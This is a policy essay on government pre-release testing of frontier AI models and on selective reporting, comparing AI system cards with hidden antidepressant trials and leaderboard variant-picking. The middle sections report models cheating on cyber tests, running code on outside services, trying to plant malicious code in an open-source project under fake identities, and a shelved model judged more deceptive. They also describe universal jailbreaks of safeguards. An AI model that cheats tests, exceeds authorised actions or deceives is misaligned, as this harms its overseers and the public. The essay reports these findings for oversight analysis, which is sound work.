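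Nearly all of these details come from the companies. NIST (2025) credits CAISI's research with the improvements and refers readers to the two companies' posts, as does UK AISI. The companies probably did not invent flaws that two governments then acknowledged, but they chose which flaws to describe, and both had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

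Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with two levels of safeguards, and only a small group of cyber defence partners got the less restricted Mythos 5. The *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

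On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone. The directive gave no details of the national security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. It found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its claim is specific enough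 for a government tester to check.

Confidential testing apparently had little to do with the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that someone reportedly briefed the centre's head, Chris Fall, on what it could do. But it attributes the order to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes a suspicion, which the administration's allies denied, that Anthropic's feud with the Defense Department over military uses of Claude also played a part.

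The public can't tell whether the earlier testers found Amazon's technique or something like it, because neither their findings nor the government's reasons are available. They may have missed it, in which case thousands of hours of testing failed to find something that the government considered serious enough to pull a model. Or they may have found something similar and thought it minor, as Anthropic did, and the officials who issued the order either disagreed or never heard about it. That would be a failure to use the testing.

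Testing had a clearer role in ending the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls four days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the models' withdrawal and the decision to restore access.

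CAISI's results may have given officials a reason to back down. But according to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had also been pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its work supports Anthropic's complaint about the order at least as much as it supports the new classifier.

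### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose job is not to test models. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making this kind of process the long-term default.

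CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

The public therefore waited about two weeks. CAISI has not published its findings, so it is unclear what the wait achieved. The administration was still designing its review framework at the time, so officials may have been compensating for the lack of rules more than responding to a problem with the model.

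AISI's tests of the same model are much better documented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks let testers use the model for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its capabilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported attack, and it released the model even though AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had also bypassed the cyber safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.5, with a jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied.

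The seriousness of a finding doesn't seem to have determined how much it affected a release. A narrow bypass of Fable 5 led a government to pull the model, while OpenAI responded to universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 by making repairs and launching it. OpenAI's decision may still have been reasonable, because it had dealt with the specific attacks that AISI reported and could ban accounts that kept probing for new ones.

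### Findings about the models' own behaviour

AISI has also reported bad behaviour by models, with less visible effect on their release. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes cyber tests in which five models took forbidden shortcuts. Over 475 runs each, the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The system card for GPT-5.6 gives a similar rate for GPT-5.6 and mentions that, during one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. OpenAI disclosed the incident and launched the model.

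On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to win over its maintainer. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers. It believes nobody was harmed.

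Both models were already in use, so the finding came too late to affect their release, but it may have affected the next one. Ticong reports that Anthropic tightened its containment and monitoring, and that in one company simulation, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 came out only five weeks after the incident, and Anthropic may have already done much of the relevant training when the incident occurred.

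### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, though it had planned to release the model in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

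That is the only refusal among the known cases. It shows that a bad result can stop a release without a government veto. It also makes the effect of government testing harder to assess, because a company willing to shelve a model based on its own evidence might also have delayed or fixed other models without outside help.

| Case | Effect on release | Who decided | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
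| AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Fixes, probably some before release | OpenAI | Fair: a detailed company account that AISI endorsed, but no dates for individual fixes |
| CAISI's and AISI's tests of Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Fixes, some before release | Anthropic | Fair: specific flaws, but the account does not separate fixes before release from later ones |
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | None; OpenAI fixed the flaws after release | OpenAI | Good on the flaws and the speed of the repair |
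| AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Fixes before release | OpenAI | Good: the company published findings that were unflattering to it |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Delay of about two weeks for the public | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Good on the delay, weak on whether test results caused it |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Loss of access after release, for 18 days | Commerce Department | Good on the order, weak on the part that government testing played |
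| AISI's cheating tests, 2026 | None known | Developers | Weak: a change might have gone unreported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Refusal | OpenAI, after its own tests | Fair: a named official gave the reason, but no government role is known |

### Would the fixes have happened anyway?

Developers and the private testers they hire also look for flaws, so they might have found the ones that governments reported. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a common AI chip. The best attack it found initially got the model to complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and OpenAI's changes cut this to zero. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

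The same was true of ChatGPT Agent a year earlier. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks to OpenAI before the launch, and that 16 of the attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

Still, AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then had to block, which suggests that its testers added something to all this effort. OpenAI hasn't published the facts needed to judge how much they added. Its system card doesn't show whether the private testers had found the same attacks, or whether AISI was testing a version that OpenAI had already finished hardening. A better way to measure what government testers contribute would be to bring them in only after the company had declared its safeguards ready, and count the serious flaws that remained. But that would be a bad way to make a model safe, since it leaves the least time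 for repairs.

Secrecy hides the most informative cases. If a developer postponed a model after a warning from CAISI, that would be strong evidence for confidential review, but neither side would have to announce it. If a developer ignored a serious warning, both sides might prefer not to disclose it. The public hears mostly about flaws that a company has fixed and is willing to discuss. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which could include several cases of either kind. Sacks and colleagues could count the FDA's refusals because they had the agency's internal letters, but nobody has published a similar count for AI.

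CAISI's publications since the reported June halt provide little evidence about whether confidential testing has changed release decisions. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, but that is an open Chinese model, like DeepSeek's, and not a confidential submission.

Counting findings would also miss any extra problems that companies fix before submitting a model because they expect outside testers to attack it. This could be the main benefit of review, but to the public it would look as if the testers had found nothing.

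### Money, staff and computing

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times as much, which would be a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. IFP, a think tank, considers CAISI's budget too small for the tasks the administration has given it. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, partly for high-security computing. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

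Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Money may explain some of this difference. But the system cards are limited evidence, because companies decide what goes into them, and CAISI may have found flaws that the companies or the government preferred to keep classified.

CAISI's staff have a strong reputation, and in mid-2026 they included Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But in April the White House removed the centre's newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In November ABC News described the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader, and PBS News reported that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Two of its teams, including the one that assesses frontier models,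 were not hiring when NIST updated its staff page on 30 September.

CISA and the NSA, which are designing the classified tests, have both lost senior leaders. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The White House also proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The NSA escaped steep cuts but went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. It presumably has plenty of computers approved for secret work and plenty of staff with security clearances. It is not public how many of those staff also know how to test a frontier model, and people with both qualifications are scarce.

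The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, many of whom work on guidance, research funding and other matters. The Commission also sought outside contractors to help evaluate the risks of general-purpose models. Using contractors is quicker than hiring staff, but some of these firms may also want work from the developers.

### What testers can do in 30 days

An early version of Executive Order 14409 allowed 90 days for review, compared with the 6 to 10 months that FDA reviewers get. According to the Brennan Center, President Trump rejected that draft over fears that it would slow innovation, and Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit was cut to 30 days.

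Thirty days is plenty of time to break a safeguard, which often took AISI only hours. It can also be enough to repair one. Anthropic built its new classifier and CAISI tested it within the 18 days of the June order, but that repair addressed only one known technique. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took from May to August because every improvement needed another round of attacks. Reviewers might find a serious flaw in the first week of a 30-day review and still run out of time before anyone could be confident in the fix.

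Governments are also limited by computing power. Repeating OpenAI's automated search in 30 days would take the equivalent of almost 1,000 A100 chips running day and night. If each chip rents for $1–2 an hour, this one type of test on one model would cost $0.7–1.4 million, or 5–9% of CAISI's annual budget.

More time and computing wouldn't solve every problem. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could finish by itself, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result reliable. AISI's July incident showed that its monitoring was not built to watch tests as they ran. The institute has since recommended real-time monitoring that can block an agent's actions.

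The Brennan Center also asks what happens if the 30 days run out while the government and the developer still disagree. The developer can apparently release the model, but after June it would know that the Commerce Department might respond with an export control.

For now, testers get much of what they need from the companies they are testing. After the June order, Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access, staff to work alongside them and a "significant compute allocation". This could make the tests considerably better, because the people who built a safeguard know where it is likely to fail. Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's work, but the law sets their fees and they can't stop paying after a bad review. An AI developer can withdraw its computing power and staff, or withhold its next model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

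## Selective reporting of drug trials and of AI tests

AI developers choose most of what the public learns about tests of their models. Drug companies used to have similar freedom over which trials they wrote up for medical journals, and the published trials were disproportionately favourable. Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how favourable they are, either by leaving out whole studies or by replacing a study's main outcome with a more favourable one. Researchers could measure it in drug trials because the FDA held results that had never appeared in a journal. As far as outsiders know, no government body holds a comparable record of AI tests.

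### How the FDA came to have a complete list

People who read only the journals can't count the trials missing from them without a list drawn up before anyone knew the results. The FDA has such a list because companies must tell it about a trial before they start. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues, 2008) quotes the agency's rule that an application must report "all controlled studies related to each proposed indication", where an indication is a condition the company wants to sell the drug for.

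The FDA also receives each trial's protocol, a plan that names the primary outcome in advance. An antidepressant trial can measure mood on several scales, on several dates and in several groups of patients. If a company checks ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. A reviewer who knows which outcome the company chose beforehand can discount favorable results on the others.

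After approving a drug, the FDA releases its reviewers' reports. Kirsch and colleagues obtained the reports on six antidepressants through a FOIA request and found 47 trials in them. The reports omitted the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo. The researchers found four of the missing results on GlaxoSmithKline's website but never found the other five, so they left two drugs out of their main analysis.

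### What the journals left out

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and four colleagues compared FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. The 74 trials included 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals did not publish 22 of these, published 11 in a way that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and published only 3 in a way that was largely in line with the FDA's judgment.

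A doctor who tracked down all 51 published trials would have found that 48 of them, or 94%, seemed to favour the drug. In the FDA's files, the figure was 51%.

Turner's team also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference in average improvement between patients on the drug and those on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated the benefit by 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

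In Kirsch and colleagues' analysis of four drugs, patients improved by 9.6 points on a standard depression scale with the drug and by 7.8 points with a placebo, a difference of 1.8 points, or an effect size of 0.32. An exaggeration of 0.10 is therefore roughly half a point, which is a substantial part of the drugs' advantage. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence had used a difference of three points, or an effect size of 0.50, as its test of whether a benefit mattered to patients. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, points out that four of Turner's 12 drugs had effect sizes above 0.50 in the journals, but none did in the FDA's data. He accepts that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

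Turner's team could not tell whether failed trials went unpublished because companies didn't write them up or because journal editors turned them down. That uncertainty doesn't arise with AI system cards, because developers publish their own and don't need an editor's approval.

The FDA had known about the negative trials all along. It approved the oldest of the 12 drugs, fluoxetine (Prozac), in December 1987, about 20 years before the comparison appeared. Its reviewers judged these drugs on the full set of trials, while doctors prescribed them based on the favorable half. So a complete confidential record can protect a regulator's decision from selective reporting while doing very little to protect the decisions of anyone who can't see it.

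Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. Researchers used the same method on drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety and found reporting bias there too, but less of it.

Ioannidis notes that the FDA's record also omits drugs that companies tested but never brought to the agency, and most trials run after approval. He illustrates the problem with a simulated drug that has a true effect size of 0.20. Companies run five small trials in each of 40 countries, and a country approves the drug only if its five trials average at least 0.20. About half the countries approve it by chance, and anyone who looks only at those countries' files will overestimate its effect, even though nobody has hidden a trial from their regulators. Companies also have some choice over how to analyse patients who drop out, as Merck did when it counted deaths in its rofecoxib trials.

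### How 50% became 81%

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, traced what happened to 105 antidepressant trials between the FDA's files and a reader's desk. They used Turner's 74 trials and added 31 of newer drugs, so their results are an extension of the 2008 comparison more than an independent check on it.

The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Leaving out trials alone therefore raised the share of positive results from 50% to 68% (52 of 77). The articles on 10 of those 25 trials also reported them as positive, by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the primary outcome for a secondary one. This raised the share to 81% (62 of 77).

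| What a reader counts | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 52 | 25 | 68% |
| Published trials, as the articles presented their results | 62 | 15 | 81% |

Missing trials added about 17 percentage points to the distortion, and switched outcomes added about 13. Readers can't detect either from the articles. They need the original plan to know that an article has switched its primary outcome.

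Many of the remaining 15 articles made it hard to see that the trial had failed. Five had abstracts that called the treatment effective even though the primary outcome showed no significant benefit. In one fluoxetine trial, the difference from placebo had a p-value of 0.10, meaning that a useless drug would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, but the article described the drug's effect as "significantly more marked" than the placebo's. Another five abstracts contained milder spin, and one article had no abstract but reported a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. Only four of the 77 published trials said plainly that the drug had not beaten the placebo. Other researchers cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, an average of 92 times against 32.

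### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for the four antidepressants that the FDA approved between February 2008 and September 2013. They found 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive.

Companies and journals reported negative trials of the newer drugs more transparently than those of the older drugs. Turner and colleagues call a trial transparently reported if a journal published it with a conclusion that agreed with the FDA's. Of the negative trials of the older drugs, 4 of 37 (11%) met that standard. (The recount differs by one from the 2008 figures.) For the newer drugs, 7 of 15 (47%) did. The effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an exaggeration of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

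All of the remaining bias came from two drugs. One of them, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones. Journals published only the positive trials, so a doctor reading them would have seen a drug that worked every time. One review article's author later found the missing trials in the FDA's files and called them "astonishingly unfavorable".

The other drug was desvenlafaxine. One of its negative trials was never published. Two more were published only in one combined article, whose positive result relied on a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out. Combining two small trials can legitimately reveal an effect that neither shows alone, so Turner and colleagues pooled the original results themselves. They found an effect size of 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, which is consistent with no effect. The combined article did not disclose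 that each trial had failed separately until the fifth page of its results section.

The researchers found no selective reporting for the two drugs approved in 2013. The improvement is encouraging, but it rests on only 15 negative trials of four drugs, and the size of the remaining exaggeration depends on which doses the researchers counted. The exaggeration disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. However, the FDA tends to approve the doses that did well in trials, so that calculation leaves out many of the results a company would want to hide.

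De Vries and colleagues found a sharper change when they grouped trials by completion date. All 25 trials completed in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones, while every unpublished negative trial had ended before 2004. That timing fits the spread of rules requiring companies to register trials publicly before starting them. But antidepressant makers were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden results, so they might have become more open without the rules.

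### What companies said when the FDA refused a drug

Until recently, when the FDA refused to approve a drug, the public usually learned the reason from the company that made it. Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and his colleagues had access to the agency's complete response letters, so they could check these accounts by comparing 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) reports that in 11 cases the company issued no press release, and likens this to leaving a whole trial unpublished.

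Where companies did issue press releases, they left out most of what the FDA had told them. The letters contained 687 statements about what was wrong with the applications, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. That percentage is a little unfair to the companies, because press releases are short and some of the FDA's complaints must have been minor. But seven letters mentioned higher mortality among patients taking the drug, which is not a minor complaint, and only one of the seven companies said so in its press release.

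Companies were just as reticent when the FDA refused even to begin a review. They disclosed 16 of 103 refuse-to-file letters and only 5% of the FDA's reasons, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. FDA staff carried out both comparisons of letters with companies' public statements, and they had an interest in showing that the agency refuses drugs for good reasons. But matching texts leaves less room for bias than judging whether the refusals were right.

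In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would start releasing complete response letters as it issued them, according to a reference in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

Outsiders can't make the same comparison for AI. OpenAI's account of why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra may have been complete, but the company had no letter from a regulator to summarise, so nobody can check whether it left anything out.

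### The best of 27 variants

The clearest evidence of selective reporting in AI concerns a popularity contest, not a safety test. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of paired matches. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

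1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Companies advertise their rankings, so small differences can matter commercially.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private variants of a model on the site and published only the score they liked best. The researchers collected about 5,800 match-ups from January to March 2025 and traced the unnamed models back to their makers. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

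Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so it will differ somewhat from the variant's true quality. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true quality. The chance that none of the 27 variants does so is 0.9772^27, or about 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one does.

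The best score among 27 equally good variants is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above their shared mean. It is 0.56 above the mean with two variants and 1.54 above with ten, so a company gets most of the benefit from its first few extra attempts.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from Cohere, where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. That is enough to climb several places, but it would raise the predicted chance that a voter prefers the copy to an equally good model only from 50% to about 53%.

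Real variants differ, so the gains can be larger. The researchers also submitted two versions of a bigger Aya model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and it is reasonable for a company to release its better version. But the score it used to choose that version is too high on average, and a new round of votes would give a fairer one. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report inconsistent gains, with about 100 points for ten variants in their summary and about 50 points for 20 in their main text.

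In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena defends its site by saying that any company can submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It also correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary statistical noise, and a single pair of scores proves little. But this point doesn't answer the main complaint, because a company that can try 27 times can exploit that noise by publishing only its best result.

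Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere competes with the companies that did well on the site, and its staff began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rivals' models. LMArena needs those rivals to keep taking part. The arithmetic holds regardless of these interests. However, Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to inflate its result but not how much it did so.

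Meta later acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it.

In a safety test, by contrast, a developer that wants to stay below a threshold for hacking ability would prefer a low score. If it tested 27 equally capable snapshots of a model and reported only the lowest result, the model would look about two standard deviations less dangerous than it was. Prompting one model in many ways and reporting the weakest result could have a similar effect. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this on purpose. Outsiders would struggle to detect it because developers run these tests on their own computers, whereas Meta's 27 variants had to appear on someone else's website.

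### What system cards leave out

System cards are much longer than journal abstracts and often contain bad news. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 described jailbreaks that AISI had found in every round of testing, which a company that wanted only to look good would have left out. Still, readers see only the tests that the developer chose to describe, and they usually can't tell what fraction of all the tests were included.

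In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed how outsiders were testing frontier models at the end of 2025. They describe public reporting as sparse and inconsistent, and cite analyses in which its quality had declined. System cards often leave out how outside testers worked, and some mention testers only in general terms. Google DeepMind frequently refers to outside assessments without naming who did them, so readers can't ask those testers what they found.

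Another obstacle is that developers and outside testers almost always negotiate their contracts privately, including the terms on what the tester may publish. Developers can therefore influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether it becomes public. Testers also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, so they may soften a harsh conclusion without being asked. Brundage and colleagues conclude that public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings.

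They are well placed to know, since some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that do this testing, and they drew on their own experience where published sources were lacking. But they are also arguing for a large new industry of AI auditors, to which several of them would presumably belong. Their survey describes practice in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks.

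Reports on smaller models can lack basic information. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a standard summary sheet for AI test results and tried to fill it in from developers' own reports. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found no safety results or outside risk assessment, and they could not fill in the measure used for six of its 11 ability scores. For OLMo 2, an American research model, they found a safety score but no outside assessment. Neither is a frontier model, so these gaps may reflect small teams and low stakes more than concealment.

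Switched outcomes would be hard to detect in AI tests even if developers published all their results. De Vries and colleagues could identify ten in drug trials because the FDA knew what each trial was meant to show. The nearest thing to a protocol in AI is the safety framework, in which a developer says how it will measure dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

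The frameworks' vague wording is a more serious obstacle to detecting selective reporting than their low marks against aviation's standards, which are unsurprising in a young industry. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition, and companies often promise only to take an action "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues say this makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks between versions without explaining why. An AI developer can decide that a test was uninformative after seeing its results without necessarily breaking any commitment, whereas a drug company that changes its primary outcome after seeing the results has broken a plan that the FDA can look up.

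Dropping a test is sometimes right, but readers can judge the decision only if they know the test exists. OpenAI announced its decision to retire its saturated tests with GPT-6 Astra, so readers can judge it.

### Why confidential review may not create the missing record

Turner's team could expose selective reporting because companies had to report every relevant trial to the FDA, the agency knew each trial's original plan, and it later released its reviews. The list of trials was complete because of the legal duty to report, not because the reviews were confidential at first.

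AI developers have no general duty to submit every evaluation, and neither CAISI's published terms nor Executive Order 14409 creates one. A government could therefore review every frontier model confidentially and still have no list of the tests that developers ran but did not submit.

Rules in the EU and California come closer to preventing selective reporting. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to choose their sample transcripts at random, but developers still make the first judgement about which evaluations are relevant. The AI Office can ask for more if it suspects that more exists. In California, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of risk from internal use, which should make the list of those assessments complete. But the duty covers only this type of risk assessment, and a summary does little to show whether the developer switched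 outcomes.

AI reviewers can run the model themselves, so a developer can't bias the government's test by hiding the results of its own earlier tests. Hidden results are therefore less damaging to AI review than to drug review, at least for dangers that testers think to look for and have the resources to test. They matter most when the developer found something unexpected during months of internal use, because a reviewer with a few weeks and no hint of the problem might never reproduce it.

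A complete list of AI tests would also be harder to define than a complete list of drug trials. A drug trial is large and expensive, with a start date and a protocol, whereas a developer may run the same automated test on hundreds of snapshots during training, with slightly different prompts each time. Most of those runs are uninformative. Requiring developers to submit all of them could overwhelm reviewers, but requiring only the important ones would again let developers choose what to report. One compromise would be to require every test that the developer planned to use in its release decision, whether or not it ended up using it. Even this would work only if the developer wrote down its plan before seeing the results.

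Psychotherapy research may resemble AI's present situation more closely than drug research does. Psychotherapies don't need FDA approval, so no regulator has a file of every trial. De Vries and colleagues describe how researchers instead started from a list of grants. The US National Institutes of Health had funded 55 trials of psychotherapy for depression, and 13 of them had never been published. The therapies did markedly worse in those 13 than in the published trials. The grant list covered only part of the field, but it predated the results, and the therapists could not edit it afterwards.

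The outside organisations that test AI models hold similar records. METR, Apollo Research, AISI and CAISI each know which models they tested and what they found, and could compare this with the developers' system cards. The comparison would miss tests that developers ran alone. It would also require the testers to disclose work that their contracts may oblige them to keep secret.

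## Reforms that opened drug data, and what they achieved

Drug regulators and companies now publish much of what they once kept secret about clinical trials, though some reforms reveal far more than others. A public register shows little more than that a trial exists, while a clinical study report is the company's full account and can run to thousands of pages. It contains the protocol, the statistical plan, summary results for every outcome and lists of data on individual patients, as *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* explains. Opening these records has made misleading claims about drugs easier to catch. There is much less evidence that it has led to better prescribing or safer approvals.

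| Reform | What the public gets, and when | What is removed | Who does the work and pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial register and results law (2007) | An entry within 21 days of the first patient enrolling; summary results normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome | Very little, since the results are summary tables | The trial's sponsor; the National Institutes of Health runs the website |
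| FDA review packages | Reviewers' reports on a newly approved drug, within 30 days of approval | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information, personal details | The FDA |
| Complete response letters (2025) | The FDA's reasons for refusing a drug, "promptly" after it writes to the company | The same, but the company's name stays in | The FDA |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) Policy 0070 (2016) | Clinical summaries and study reports; the target is 120 days after the EMA's expert committee gives its opinion | Personal data, and commercial information if the EMA agrees that it is confidential | The company prepares the public version and the EMA checks it |
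| Health Canada's public release (2019) | Much the same documents; the target is 120 days after the final decision | Personal data and a narrow class of business information | The company prepares the public version and Health Canada checks it |

### Trial registers and posted results

Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials in 1997, and the website ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Many companies ignored it until 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials unless they had been registered before the first patient enrolled. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to register most drug trials after Phase I and to post summary results. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the results requirement to drugs that the FDA had never approved, and required sponsors to post the protocol too.

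Many sponsors still don't comply. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule. They reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and on time for 41%. The FDA can fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but by then it had not fined anyone. Companies posted results on time more often than universities and hospitals did, perhaps because companies expect to need the FDA's goodwill again.

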